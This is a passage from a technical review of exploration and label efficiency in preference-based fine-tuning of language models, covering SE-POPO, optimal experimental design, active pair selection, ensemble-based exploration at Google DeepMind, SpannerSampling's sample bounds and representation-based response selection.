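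Lopsided labels are also less noisy, which partly makes up for the smaller slope. With n labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is 1/√(n·slope). A standard error of 0.1 takes 400 labels at a gap of 0 and about 15,000 at a gap of 5, so the number needed rises by a factor of about 38, rather than the 38² it would be if the noise stayed constant.

This flattening is why bounds for online preference learning contain factors exponential in R_max. A typical proof bounds the policy's lost reward by its errors in reward, but the labels only limit its errors in win probability. If reward gaps can be as large as R_max, converting errors in win probability into errors in reward can multiply them by up to one over the sigmoid's slope at R_max, which is about exp(R_max). This factor is about 150 at R_max = 5 and 22,000 at R_max = 10.

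### Changing the comparison response

The size of the gap depends on what the learner compares each new response with. XPO and several similar methods use a response from π_ref. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this works badly once the policy has improved, because its responses then almost always beat the reference responses, whether or not better ones exist.

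Suppose a reference response has reward 0, a good response has reward 5 and the best has reward 6. Against the reference response, the good one wins 99.3% of the time and the best wins 99.8%. Separating these win rates by two standard errors takes about 4,100 labels. Comparing the good and best responses directly takes about 15 labels, because the best wins 73% of the time.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the comparison response as the policy improves:

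1. Let the sampler, π_sam, be the policy that supplies comparison responses, and set it to π_ref.
2. Start a new policy at π_ref. In each of T rounds, draw y from the current policy and y′ from the sampler, get a label, and choose the policy that minimises

 Σ (DPO loss on each pair) − α · E[ σ( β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β·log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] ) ].

3. Use a uniform mixture of the T policies as the new sampler, and go back to step 2. After about R_max passes, return the latest mixture.

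The bonus is the policy's predicted win rate against the sampler. Win rates can't exceed 1, so the bonus barely increases when the estimated advantage rises from 10 to 20.

When the sampler is much worse than the best response, the best response wins nearly every comparison, and T rounds are enough to find a policy that wins almost as often. Even a 73% win rate requires a reward advantage of about 1, so each pass improves the sampler by a roughly constant amount. After about R_max passes, few responses are much better than the sampler's. Chen and colleagues prove that when a response is at most 1 better than its comparison response, its lost reward is at most 20·R_max times its lost win probability, which makes the conversion factor linear in R_max instead of exponential.

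The resulting guarantee needs on the order of

d · R_max⁷ · log N / ε²

labels, where N is the number of candidate rewards and the win probabilities are linear in d features. At R_max = 10, the seventh power is 10 million, compared with 2 × 10^17 for XPO's exp(4·R_max). It's still a large number, and it is below a single factor of exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21. The theorem matters mainly because Xie and colleagues had suspected that the exponential factor was unavoidable.

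The guarantee is for reward without a KL penalty and requires β to shrink as T grows, so it gives no rate for reaching the target policy at a fixed β. It also assumes that the best policy has a moderate KL divergence from π_ref. This condition is mild because a best response with a reference probability of one in a billion contributes only about 21 to the divergence.

Computing the bonus requires fresh responses from the policy at every gradient step, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They dropped the term for y, which leaves a bonus of α·E[σ(−β·log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)])], and proved that the win-rate guarantee still holds when β is small. Like XPO's bonus, it rewards the policy for making the comparison response less likely, but it can't exceed α, so the policy can't lower its loss indefinitely by suppressing that response.

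They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, with a reward model as the labeller.

| Measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out training prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, same labeller | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench, multi-turn chat | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
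| Average response length | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

The gains are small on the prompts most like the training data, and SE-POPO's answers are about 4% longer than DPO's. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the choice of comparison response more directly by running iterative DPO with both responses from the latest policy, and again with one of the two from π_ref. After three iterations, the first version beat the starting model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%. The average rewards differ more, but the results table appears to swap the two final values. If those values are switched back to match the main results, average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 between the last two iterations when both responses came from the latest policy, and from −4.09 to −2.63 when one came from π_ref.

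The sigmoid predicts a modest difference here. At a win rate of 90%, a label carries about a third as much information as at 50%. The effect should be much larger on questions with a single correct answer, where a good response nearly always wins. For such tasks, a recent strong policy is a better source of comparison responses than π_ref, though a few comparisons with π_ref responses still protect against an early mistake.

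### Optimal design on feature differences

A pair can be closely matched and still be useless, like two copies of the same answer. If the reward of a response y is θ·φ(y), a comparison depends only on the difference z = φ(y) − φ(y′). Each label adds

(slope at θ·z) · z zᵀ

to an information matrix H, and the variance of the estimated reward difference in any direction v is about vᵀH⁻¹v. Near-duplicates have the steepest slope, but their z is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to H.

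Choosing the differences z to keep these variances small is a classical problem in statistics called optimal experimental design. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance over the candidate differences, and a D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H.

For example, suppose the responses in 99% of the pairs that the policy produces differ only in tone, with z = (1, 0), and those in the other 1% differ only in whether they check a calculation, with z = (0, 1). All gaps are small, so the slope is about 0.25. With 1,000 labels on random pairs, the standard error is 0.064 for tone and 0.63 for checking. Splitting the labels equally between the two kinds of pair makes both standard errors 0.089. Random pairs would need 50,000 labels to reach 0.089 for checking.

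Let M be the average of z zᵀ under a design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that, for any set of differences that spans d dimensions, some design makes zᵀM⁻¹z at most d for every difference in the set. In the example, this quantity is 2 for both differences under the equal split, but 1.01 for tone and 100 for checking under random pairs.

#### Two policies per comparison

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the KL-penalised objective. In each round, a main policy maximises the penalised objective under the current reward estimate. The method then chooses a second policy, the "enhancer", to make the reward difference between its responses and the main policy's as uncertain as possible, measured with the inverse information matrix. The enhancer must be close enough to the main policy that it could still be optimal, so the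 method doesn't collect labels on nonsensical responses just because they are unfamiliar. The analysis uses a minimum slope of 1/(2 + exp(−B) + exp(B)), which is the slope of the sigmoid at a gap of B.

The enhancer is very hard to compute for a language model, so Xiong and colleagues approximated it with variants of the main policy. Their best model, trained from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, reached a win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2. As Chen and colleagues point out, such experiments test a heuristic version rather than the algorithm in the theorem. According to Kim and colleagues, the theoretical version needs batches of order d/ε² and at least order d rounds, with a new exploration policy each time. If d, the number of features, is 4,096, that could mean thousands of rounds.

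#### A design that needs two rounds

Kim and colleagues avoid this by computing the design before any training. They call it a preferential G-optimal design and build it in three steps:

1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that minimises the largest standardised distance between any response's features and the distribution's average. Comparisons depend only on these centred features.
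2. Using the centred features, find a G-optimal design over prompts and responses together, and keep only its distribution over prompts.
3. Draw prompts from step 2 and responses from step 1.

The learner then runs DPO twice, drawing half of each batch from the design and half from the current policy. The design half makes the first estimate accurate enough in every direction that the resulting policy covers the target well. The second batch then improves the estimate in the directions in which the target policy's features vary. To reach error ε in those directions, with β of order 1/R, where R bounds the distance between the reference policy and the target, each batch needs on the order of d·R²/ε² labels, ignoring logarithms. This bound doesn't include the coverage coefficient, and the target's features no longer need some minimum variance in every direction.

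In the two-response case, the design draws each response half the time. If half the labelled pairs come from the design, at least a quarter of all labelled pairs are mixed, so collecting the 76 mixed pairs takes about 300 labels instead of 20,000.

This design assumes that the learner can list every response and produce any of them on request. Kim and colleagues' algorithm solves a separate design problem for every prompt, and they leave open whether this is necessary. They tested on-policy training on language models, but not this design. A practitioner can compute a design over a pool of sampled responses, but it can't give any weight to good responses outside the pool.

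Neural reward models also aren't linear in fixed features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that methods based on the information matrix often rely on a local approximation to the model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good this approximation is.

### When to stop labelling a pair

G-optimal and D-optimal designs consider how wide the uncertainty is but not where it lies. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that this wastes labels. If the estimated reward difference for a pair is 3 ± 1, the learner already knows which response is better. If it is 0.2 ± 0.5, the order is still unclear, although the interval is narrower. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

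(half-width of the interval) − |estimated difference|,

which is −2 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal method. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, and the reward difference is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number e. A G-optimal method keeps labelling all the pairs almost equally until it has determined which response is better in the closest pair, which takes on the order of d/e² labels. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs and needs on the order of d + 1/e². With d = 100 and e = 0.1, the G-optimal method needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

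Zhao and Jun also give a more complex algorithm and prove a bound for it that adapts to the difficulty of each problem. The bound's main term is within a constant factor of the best possible if the true differences are bounded, and that factor is about 19 if they can be as large as 5. After choosing its pairs, the algorithm has annotators label all of them again, because the confidence bound used in the proof doesn't hold for labels collected adaptively.

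In tests on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the greedy rule chose 50 pairs at a time, using a linear reward model on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on its pairs predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on pairs from any of the five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated difference, started slowly and caught up later. The trained reward models also chose among eight responses to new prompts. Two larger reward models favoured the choices made by the models trained with the greedy rule, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

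In a synthetic test of the more complex algorithm, uncertainty sampling performed far worse than all the other methods. The 40 hardest of the 100 pairs all differed along the same direction. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on those pairs, which gave little information about the other directions.

Zhao and Jun want to order every pair correctly, but a KL-regularised learner doesn't need that. If two responses have equal weight under the target and their rewards differ by 0.01, a learner that reverses the difference at β = 0.1 loses only about 0.0005. Finding the right order with two standard errors of confidence would take about 160,000 labels. A practitioner who uses the greedy rule should therefore stop once the loss from an error in the remaining differences would be smaller than the required accuracy.

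*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. This suits cases where the pairs serve directly as training examples, because a clear contrast shows the policy what to change and annotators rarely mislabel it. Pairs close in quality are better for measuring reward. A two-stage pipeline can use both by having annotators label uncertain pairs, then training the policy on clear contrasts scored by the reward model.

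### Allocating samples by their effect on the target policy

In November 2026, Liu answered a version of the question of how much to sample each response when only the target policy's performance counts. The result covers small problems with known rewards and random transitions between situations. Each combination of situation and action gets a weight c, equal to the noise in its outcome times the effect of an estimation error there on the final loss. When the number of samples is large, the best plan samples each combination in proportion to √c. Liu proves that no adaptive method can improve on the leading term of the resulting loss.

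With K combinations, sampling them all equally makes the loss larger by a factor of

K · Σc / (Σ√c)²,

which lies between 1 and K. If one of five combinations has c = 100 and the others have c = 1, the factor is 5 × 104/14², or about 2.7, and the best plan gives that combination 71% of the samples. In simulations on three small problems, the best allocation reduced the loss by factors of 2.57, 1.52 and 2.23, close to the predicted values.

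For a single decision with equally noisy outcomes, √c is proportional to √(π*(1 − π*)), where π* is the target's probability for the response. Suppose three responses have target probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. The best shares of the samples are then about 45.5%, 45.5% and 9%. The rare response gets nine times as many samples as it would under the target policy, because a few samples would leave its reward too uncertain. A response with a target probability of one in a million gets only about 0.1%, however uncertain its reward is.

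The theorem doesn't cover comparison labels, and the weights depend on the target policy, which the learner doesn't know. Liu suggests estimating the weights from a pilot sample but leaves this to future work. For now, the result supports a rough guideline for preference data, which is to spread labels more evenly than the current policy would, but not to label responses that no plausible target policy would produce.

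### Google DeepMind's experiments

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested selection rules with language models at a larger scale. They represent uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, a model that produces many plausible reward estimates instead of one. Theirs is an ensemble of small networks that share the language model's internal representation of a response. The networks start from different random weights, so their estimates differ where labels are scarce.

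#### The 2024 study of selection rules

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, drew 100 responses to each prompt from Gemini Nano, a small language model, and compared four ways of choosing two of them:

- Passive exploration labels two ordinary samples.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high estimated reward but ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the ensemble.
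- Double Thompson sampling picks one network at random and takes the response it scores highest, then repeats this with other networks until it has a different second response.

Suppose six of ten networks rank response A first, four rank B first, and all ten rate C as poor but disagree about how poor. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B. Infomax may choose a pair containing C, although finding out how poor C is would not change which response is best.

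The ensemble had ten networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro supplied the labels in batches of 32. To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 Gemini Nano responses, then compared that response with an ordinary one.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many labels to match the performance of passive exploration with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept refining estimates for responses already known to be poor. On one prompt, Boltzmann exploration settled on a response that the labeller preferred only 42.5% of the time. Double Thompson sampling also favoured that response for a while, but its uncertainty range still included the correct answer, so it kept collecting labels and recovered.

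These experiments trained only the reward model and left Gemini Nano unchanged. They show that selecting which responses to compare helps a reward model identify the best of 100 available responses, but they do not show that it helps a policy generate responses it would otherwise almost never produce.

#### The 2026 study of online learning

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also trained the language model, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It chose between responses at random, with probabilities set by its scores under the Bradley-Terry model. The study used 200,000 training prompts, covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. It compared four algorithms.

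| Algorithm | Source of responses | Pair to label | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting policy | Two random samples | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest policy | Two random samples | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | Two of 16 samples, at random | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | The two of 16 with the most varied predictions | Every 64 labels |

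Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier studies of active methods reported two- to fivefold reductions in labels on narrower sets of prompts.

The tenfold saving comes from several changes, of which exploration is only one. Online RLHF already draws its responses from the improving policy, updates both models every 64 labels, and trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses. The offline baseline trains on random pairs, and fewer of them per prompt, so the comparison holds the number of labels equal but not the amount of computation.

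Another change is the "affirmative nudge". For a pair (Y, Y′), the basic update raises or lowers the log-probability of Y in proportion to

p − 1/2,

where p is the reward model's probability that Y wins. The algorithm also processes the pair in reverse order, and the two signals add up to zero. The nudge adds a small positive number to both, so on balance the sampled responses become slightly more likely. Without it, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge. Online training without a reward model beat offline RLHF but was not competitive with the full online method.

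The fairest test of exploration is the comparison between online RLHF and information-directed exploration, because both use the nudge and the same update schedule. They differ in how they choose pairs and in the latter's use of an ensemble, which adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. Asghari and colleagues report that the larger reward head used with the ensemble didn't help the other algorithms, so extra capacity probably doesn't explain the difference. Their plot shows a large further improvement from exploration, but they don't say how many labels this saves. The tenfold gain shouldn't be credited to exploration alone.

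The selection rule is essentially infomax, which had underperformed in 2024. It probably worked better this time because the candidates came from a policy that kept improving, so fewer labels were wasted on poor responses. Nobody has compared the rule with double Thompson sampling in this setting.

The same labeller supplied the training labels and the final win rates, so the study doesn't show how the method handles errors in the labels. The KL penalty also pulled the policy towards a moving average of its own recent versions instead of the original π_ref. The win rates therefore don't measure how close the policy came to the target policy at a fixed β.

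The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

to the results and predicted that their method with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. That is 5,000 times more labels than the offline runs used. Such a prediction is very sensitive to b. If b were 0.1, halving the share of lost comparisons would take 1,024 times as many labels, but at b = 0.12 it would take only about 320 times as many.

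### Making the choices in order

The candidate pool comes before the selection rule, because a rule can only choose responses that are in the pool. In the two-response case at β = 0.02, even 100 draws from π_ref usually miss the better response. If the pools contain only paraphrases of one answer, a better selection rule won't help, and the practitioner needs more draws or another source of responses.

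The next choice is how to estimate uncertainty. An information matrix takes little compute if the features are frozen, and an ensemble suits a reward model that changes during training. Both fail when the shared representation omits the relevant difference between responses, because every network can then make the same error with high confidence. A small ensemble can also miss promising responses. If a response has a 5% chance of being the best, the chance that none of ten independent networks ranks it first is 60%, compared with 0.6% for 100 networks.

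Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal these problems. In the 2024 study, a single reward model and an ensemble predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting pairs of labels jointly, which tests whether a model captures how its errors are related. Another useful check is whether disagreement within the ensemble is higher on response pairs that it gets wrong, especially pairs with unusual responses.

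Double Thompson sampling is a sensible default when the pool contains many poor responses, because it compares only responses that could plausibly be the best. Choosing the pair with a predicted win rate closest to 50% is risky, since near-duplicates always qualify. Choosing the pair on which an ensemble of networks disagrees most avoids this, because every network predicts about 50% for two versions of the same answer. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the least informative pair of answers to a question about sentiment was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." But disagreement alone can favour bad responses with uncertain rewards. Restricting the choice to responses that some network ranks near the top limits the number of comparisons wasted on them.

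Batch size depends mostly on how quickly labels arrive. AI annotators allow updates every 64 labels, while people may need batches of thousands. The main danger of a large batch is that all the top-ranked pairs provide information about the same reward difference. Suppose the standard error of that difference is 1. Four labels on closely matched pairs reduce it to 0.71, and 64 labels reduce it to 0.24. Spreading the 64 labels evenly over 16 unrelated reward differences, each with a standard error of 1, reduces all 16 standard errors to 0.71, which is usually more useful.

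A simple way to spread out the pairs in a batch is to add each chosen pair to the information matrix before choosing the next. This needs no label, because the matrix depends on the features and the current reward estimate. Allowing only one pair per prompt also helps, but pairs from different prompts can still share the same uncertain feature. Choosing a tenth of each batch at random provides a fair test set. If the reward model improves on the selected pairs but not on the random ones, the selection rule has probably concentrated on too narrow a set of differences.

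## Finding rare responses by drawing more samples

When good responses are rare, a selection rule needs a very large pool to choose from. Enlarging the pool requires more model samples but no more labels. Foster and colleagues proved that exploration can make the number of labels independent of the coverage coefficient C, but that on some problems the number of samples still has to grow with C.

### Two separate budgets

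In their setting, the learner can make two kinds of request. A label request sends a response to the annotator, who returns a numerical reward. A sampling request sends a prompt to the model, which returns one response along with its feature vector φ(y). The learner has no information about the features of responses the model hasn't yet generated.

A learner with weak sampling access can draw only from π_ref, which requires just a frozen model. Strong access lets it pick any parameter vector θ and draw from the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(θ·φ/β), as if it had already trained that policy.

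Online DPO labels every response it draws, so poor coverage equally increases the number of samples and labels it needs. XPO needs a number of labels that doesn't depend on C, but nobody had shown how to minimise its non-convex loss efficiently, even when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features.

### Why poor coverage still costs samples

The lower bound comes from a problem with one prompt and one hidden good response. The reference policy produces the hidden response, which has reward 1, with a small probability p, and otherwise produces a common response with reward 0. The hidden response's feature vector is θ*, a random unit vector in d dimensions, and every other response has a feature vector of zero. Labels on the common response therefore give no information about θ*.

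With strong access, the learner can try to guess the direction. If it samples with parameter θ, the hidden response appears with probability

p·exp(θ·θ*/β) / [1 − p + p·exp(θ·θ*/β)].

The chance of drawing the hidden response is at most about e·p unless θ·θ* exceeds β. Until that response appears, every answer the learner gets is the same, so its choice of θ is no better than a random guess. In d dimensions, the chance that a guess of length at most 1 has θ·θ* above β is at most exp(−β²d/2). The learner must therefore either try a huge number of directions or draw about 1/p responses.

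Foster and colleagues set p to the larger of 1/C and exp(−1/(2β)), and conclude that the learner needs on the order of

min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }

samples. The only way around this is to request labels for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text. The bound includes exp(1/(2β)) because the KL penalty for producing the hidden response grows as p shrinks, and at this value of p it is still worth at least half of its reward.

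When the number of dimensions d is at least 1/β³, the first term is at least as large as the second, and the bound has the form min{C, exp(R_max/β)}, apart from the factor of 2 in the exponent. At β = 0.1 this requires 1,000 dimensions, and the exponential term is 148. At β = 0.02 it requires 125,000 dimensions, far more than the 4,096 of a typical hidden layer. With d = 4,096 and β = 0.02, exp(β²d/2) is only about 2.3, so the theorem rules out almost nothing for a learner with strong access. A learner that can draw only from π_ref still finds the hidden response with probability p per draw, whatever d is.

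The construction excludes two things that can help in practice: features that common responses share with the rare one, and good responses from an expert or a stronger model.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose sample count grows only in proportion to C and whose label count doesn't depend on C at all. It needs only weak access. For a pair of responses, let z = φ(y) − φ(y′), and let V be the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs labelled in step 1, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The pair's novelty is √(zᵀV⁻¹z), the measure of unfamiliarity in DEPO's bonus. The algorithm works as follows:

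1. Take a prompt and draw many pairs of responses from π_ref. Label the first pair whose novelty exceeds a threshold ν, add it to V, and go on to the next prompt. If no pair is novel enough, label nothing for that prompt.
2. Fit the reward parameters θ to all the labels so far.
3. Take a new prompt and draw y′ from π_ref. Then draw y from π_ref reweighted by exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is θ·z if the novelty of the pair is at most ν, and 0 otherwise.
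4. Label y and y′, add them to the data, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the learner picks one of the policies from step 3 at random.

In step 1, the learner labels at most about d/ν² pairs, up to a logarithmic factor, however many it draws. This is because each labelled pair multiplies the determinant of V by at least 1 + ν², and the determinant can't keep growing at that rate when the features are bounded. The novelty test is closely related to optimal design, but it works on responses the model has generated and doesn't need a list of all possible responses.

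Although the algorithm is meant to explore, Step 3 ignores reward estimates in unfamiliar directions, because using them could make the fitted policy far harder to sample than the target. The algorithm sets ν so that in familiar directions the estimate is wrong by at most β, which changes a response's weight by a factor of at most e. Unfamiliar responses keep their reference weight relative to y′, so even a large overestimate of their reward can't pull the policy towards them. If the familiar directions hold at least half of the target's weight, no response is more than 2e²·C times as likely under the fitted policy as under π_ref.

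The learner draws y by rejection sampling. It first draws a batch from π_ref and averages exp(r̂/β) over it to estimate the normalising constant as Ẑ. It then draws fresh responses from π_ref and accepts each one with probability exp(r̂/β)/(M·Ẑ), where M is a threshold large enough to keep this probability below 1. The first accepted response is a sample from the reweighted policy, obtained without training that policy.

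#### A small example

Suppose that 99.8% of the pairs drawn from π_ref differ only in tone, with z = (1, 0), and 0.2% differ only in whether the response checks a calculation, with z = (0, 1). V starts as the identity matrix, and the learner labels a pair when zᵀV⁻¹z exceeds 0.1. After k labels on tone, zᵀV⁻¹z is 1/(1 + k) for a tone pair, so the learner labels only the first nine. It also labels the first nine pairs that differ in checking. Finding those nine takes 4,500 pairs, or 9,000 responses, on average, of which the learner labels 18 pairs. If pairs that differ in checking were ten times rarer, it would draw 90,000 responses on average and still label 18 pairs.

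Now suppose the labels are exact scores and a check adds 0.5 to the reward. About 0.1% of reference responses include a check. At β = 0.05, reweighting multiplies the odds of including one by exp(10), or about 22,000, so about 96% of the exploratory responses include a check. An ideal rejection sampler needs about 957 reference draws for each exploratory response. Ten exploratory responses therefore require about 9,600 more draws but only ten more labelled pairs.

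Comparison labels need a much stricter threshold, because nine comparisons leave a standard error of about 0.67 in the estimated reward difference. Reducing this error to 0.05, the value of β here, takes about 1,700 comparisons of checking pairs, and finding that many pairs takes about 1.7 million draws.

#### The bounds and their constants

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and assumes numerical rewards that are linear in d features.

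| Method | Labels | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least min{C, exp(R_max/β)} on some problems | Same as labels |
| XPO | d²/ε² | Same as labels, if the learner can minimise the loss |
| SpannerSampling | d²·R_max²/(β·min{ε, β}) | C·(R_max²/β²)·(labels)² |

The sample bound contains the square of the label count because the number of prompts in step 1 and the number of pairs drawn for each prompt both grow with the required accuracy. With d = 10, R_max = 1, β = 0.02, ε = 0.01 and C = 518, the formulas give 500,000 labels and about 3 × 10^17 samples. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could lower the exponents in the sample bound.

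The algorithm's constants are large too. The proof sets M = 8e²·C, which is about 30,600 at C = 518. The batch for estimating Ẑ contains 4M·log(4/δ) draws, where δ is one divided by the number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds, that is about a million draws for every exploratory response. The learner then needs another 30,600 draws on average before it accepts one. With the exact normalising constant and M set to the true density ratio of 518, it would need only 518. Setting M also requires an estimate of C, which nobody has before collecting labels.

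The final policy works by filtering reference samples, so even after learning ends, each answer to a user still takes on the order of C draws. A developer could fine-tune an ordinary model on the filtered answers, but the theorem doesn't cover the fine-tuned model.

For comparison labels, the learner replaces the least-squares fit in step 2 with the Bradley-Terry loss. The guarantee then requires about exp(R_max) times as many labels, the usual factor.

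### Why a better training loss may not be enough

SpannerSampling labels only some of the responses it draws. A method with an exploration bonus instead changes the policy and labels whatever the new policy produces. Foster and colleagues call a method "proper" if every response it labels is an ordinary draw from some policy in the trained class. Online DPO, XPO and any other method that explores by minimising a loss over that class are proper, whatever the loss.

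They prove that no proper method can be efficient in both labels and computing time on every problem of this kind, even if "efficient" allows computing time to grow as a power of exp(1/β). The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard but unproved conjecture that no algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than brute force.

The proof turns such a puzzle into a preference problem. Each coordinate of θ represents a true-or-false variable, and each rare response represents a clause, such as "x₁ is true, x₂ is false and x₃ is true". The response for this example has features of 1/3, −1/3 and 1/3 in those coordinates. θ·φ is 1 if θ fully matches all three requirements, and at most 2/3 if any sign is wrong. The reference policy almost always produces an uninformative "null" response, and gives the clause responses a total probability of exp(−1/β).

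A full match multiplies a clause response's weight by exp(1/β), which cancels its rarity. If one sign is wrong, the weight at β = 0.02 is still about 17 million times too small. The policy therefore almost never produces an informative response unless θ satisfies a good share of the clauses, and finding such a θ means solving the puzzle, at least approximately.

A learner can avoid the puzzle by filtering its samples. It draws about exp(1/β) responses from π_ref, discards the copies of the null response, and labels one of the others. A proper method may draw as many responses, but it can't choose among them before labelling.

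How much this matters for real models is unclear. The theorem covers policies that are linear in fixed features, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. It is also a worst-case result, and nothing suggests that a language model's features encode hard logic puzzles. Gradient training often succeeds on problems whose worst cases are intractable. A neural network may also be able to represent a filtered policy that the linear class can't. Foster and colleagues call efficient exploration with nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question they leave open. They expect the idea of searching for representative responses to carry over, though with a different measure of novelty.

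The theorem doesn't apply to a method that chooses which samples to label, even if it only chooses two of 16. So the result gives a reason to filter the policy's samples before annotators label them, but it doesn't show that exploration bonuses fail in practice.

### Exploring token by token

The token-level coefficient is the largest ratio of the target policy's probability to the reference policy's for any single next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Even if this coefficient is only 2, C can reach 2^100, or about 10^30, over 100 tokens.

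Foster and colleagues' MultiTurnSpannerSampling is a version of their algorithm whose sample count depends on the token-level coefficient. It keeps a collection of informative unfinished responses and tries different continuations of them. Working backwards from the last position, it learns which next tokens lead to good endings. Annotators still score only complete responses. The algorithm can also use longer chunks as actions instead of tokens, such as the lemmas of a proof.

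*Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) gives a simple model of why reusing partial work helps. In the model, a solution needs L intermediate conclusions, and each attempt finds each of them independently with probability p. An attempt from scratch therefore finds them all with probability p^L. With L = 10 and p = 0.5, getting a complete solution with 95% probability takes about 3,070 attempts. If the solver can carry correct conclusions over to later attempts, it only has to find each one once, and eight attempts are enough to reach the same probability. The model assumes that the solver can tell which conclusions are worth keeping, which is often the hard part.

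The token-level theorem similarly assumes that the target policy's next-token probabilities come from the reference policy's by a reweighting that is linear in the features of the text so far. A reward that is linear in the features of the response doesn't guarantee this, because the value of a first token depends on all the ways the response might continue, and in particular on whether a rare but excellent ending remains possible. For the assumption to hold, the features at that point must already contain this information in linear form.

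The label and sample counts are polynomial in the number of features, the response length and the other quantities, but the exponents are much higher than for SpannerSampling. Foster and colleagues present the theorem as a proof of concept. It shows that sequence-level coverage isn't always the right measure of difficulty, but it doesn't yet give a method practitioners could run.

### Picking diverse responses from a large pool

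The first step of SpannerSampling is easy to try on real models. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested a variant of this step called RepExp. For each question, the model writes a large pool of responses. RepExp represents each one by the same kind of hidden-layer average that DEPO uses. It starts with a random response, then repeatedly adds the one most novel relative to those already chosen.

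The feedback in these experiments came from a verifier that marked responses right or wrong, not from comparisons. The main measure was how many responses the verifier had to check before it found a correct one. The baseline checked responses from the same pool in random order, so both methods used the same number of samples.

With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, RepExp improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming benchmark and the number puzzle Game of 24. The gains were largest on hard questions, where correct answers are rarest. On the hardest Game of 24 questions, RepExp reduced the number of checks needed with Microsoft's Phi-4 model to about a third.

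RepExp gave no benefit or made things worse for weak models such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, probably because their hidden states don't separate different solution strategies well. It also failed on a pool sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect this happened because incoherent responses look novel without being correct. On the other four pools they tried with a 7-billion-parameter model, RepExp needed between a third and a sixth as many checks as random selection.

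A large pool is wasteful if the method discards most of it, so Tuyls and colleagues also tried adding the novelty bonus to each token's score during generation. On the 200 hardest solvable questions in the MATH benchmark, this version solved fewer than ordinary sampling at small budgets, but more once the budget passed 512 to 640 responses. It also needs at least one extra pass through the model for every token.

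The largest reduction in checks came in protein design, where checking a candidate properly requires laboratory work. A protein model generated 2,048 sequences for each target length, and structure-prediction software scored their plausibility. RepExp needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible sequence, compared with 240.3 for random selection. These were simulated checks, not laboratory tests, but drawing more samples should help most in this kind of task.

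Later attempts to diversify samples had mixed results. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) keeps a population of partial responses as the model writes, and resamples them in a way meant to preserve variety. Compared with a standard resampling rule, this raised the share of problems with at least one correct response in the final population in 13 of 15 combinations of three Qwen models and five benchmarks. On a set of competition problems, the share rose from 17.8% to 22.2% for the mathematics model. For the general 7-billion-parameter model, it didn't change on that set and fell from 50.5% to 49.0% on graduate-level science questions.

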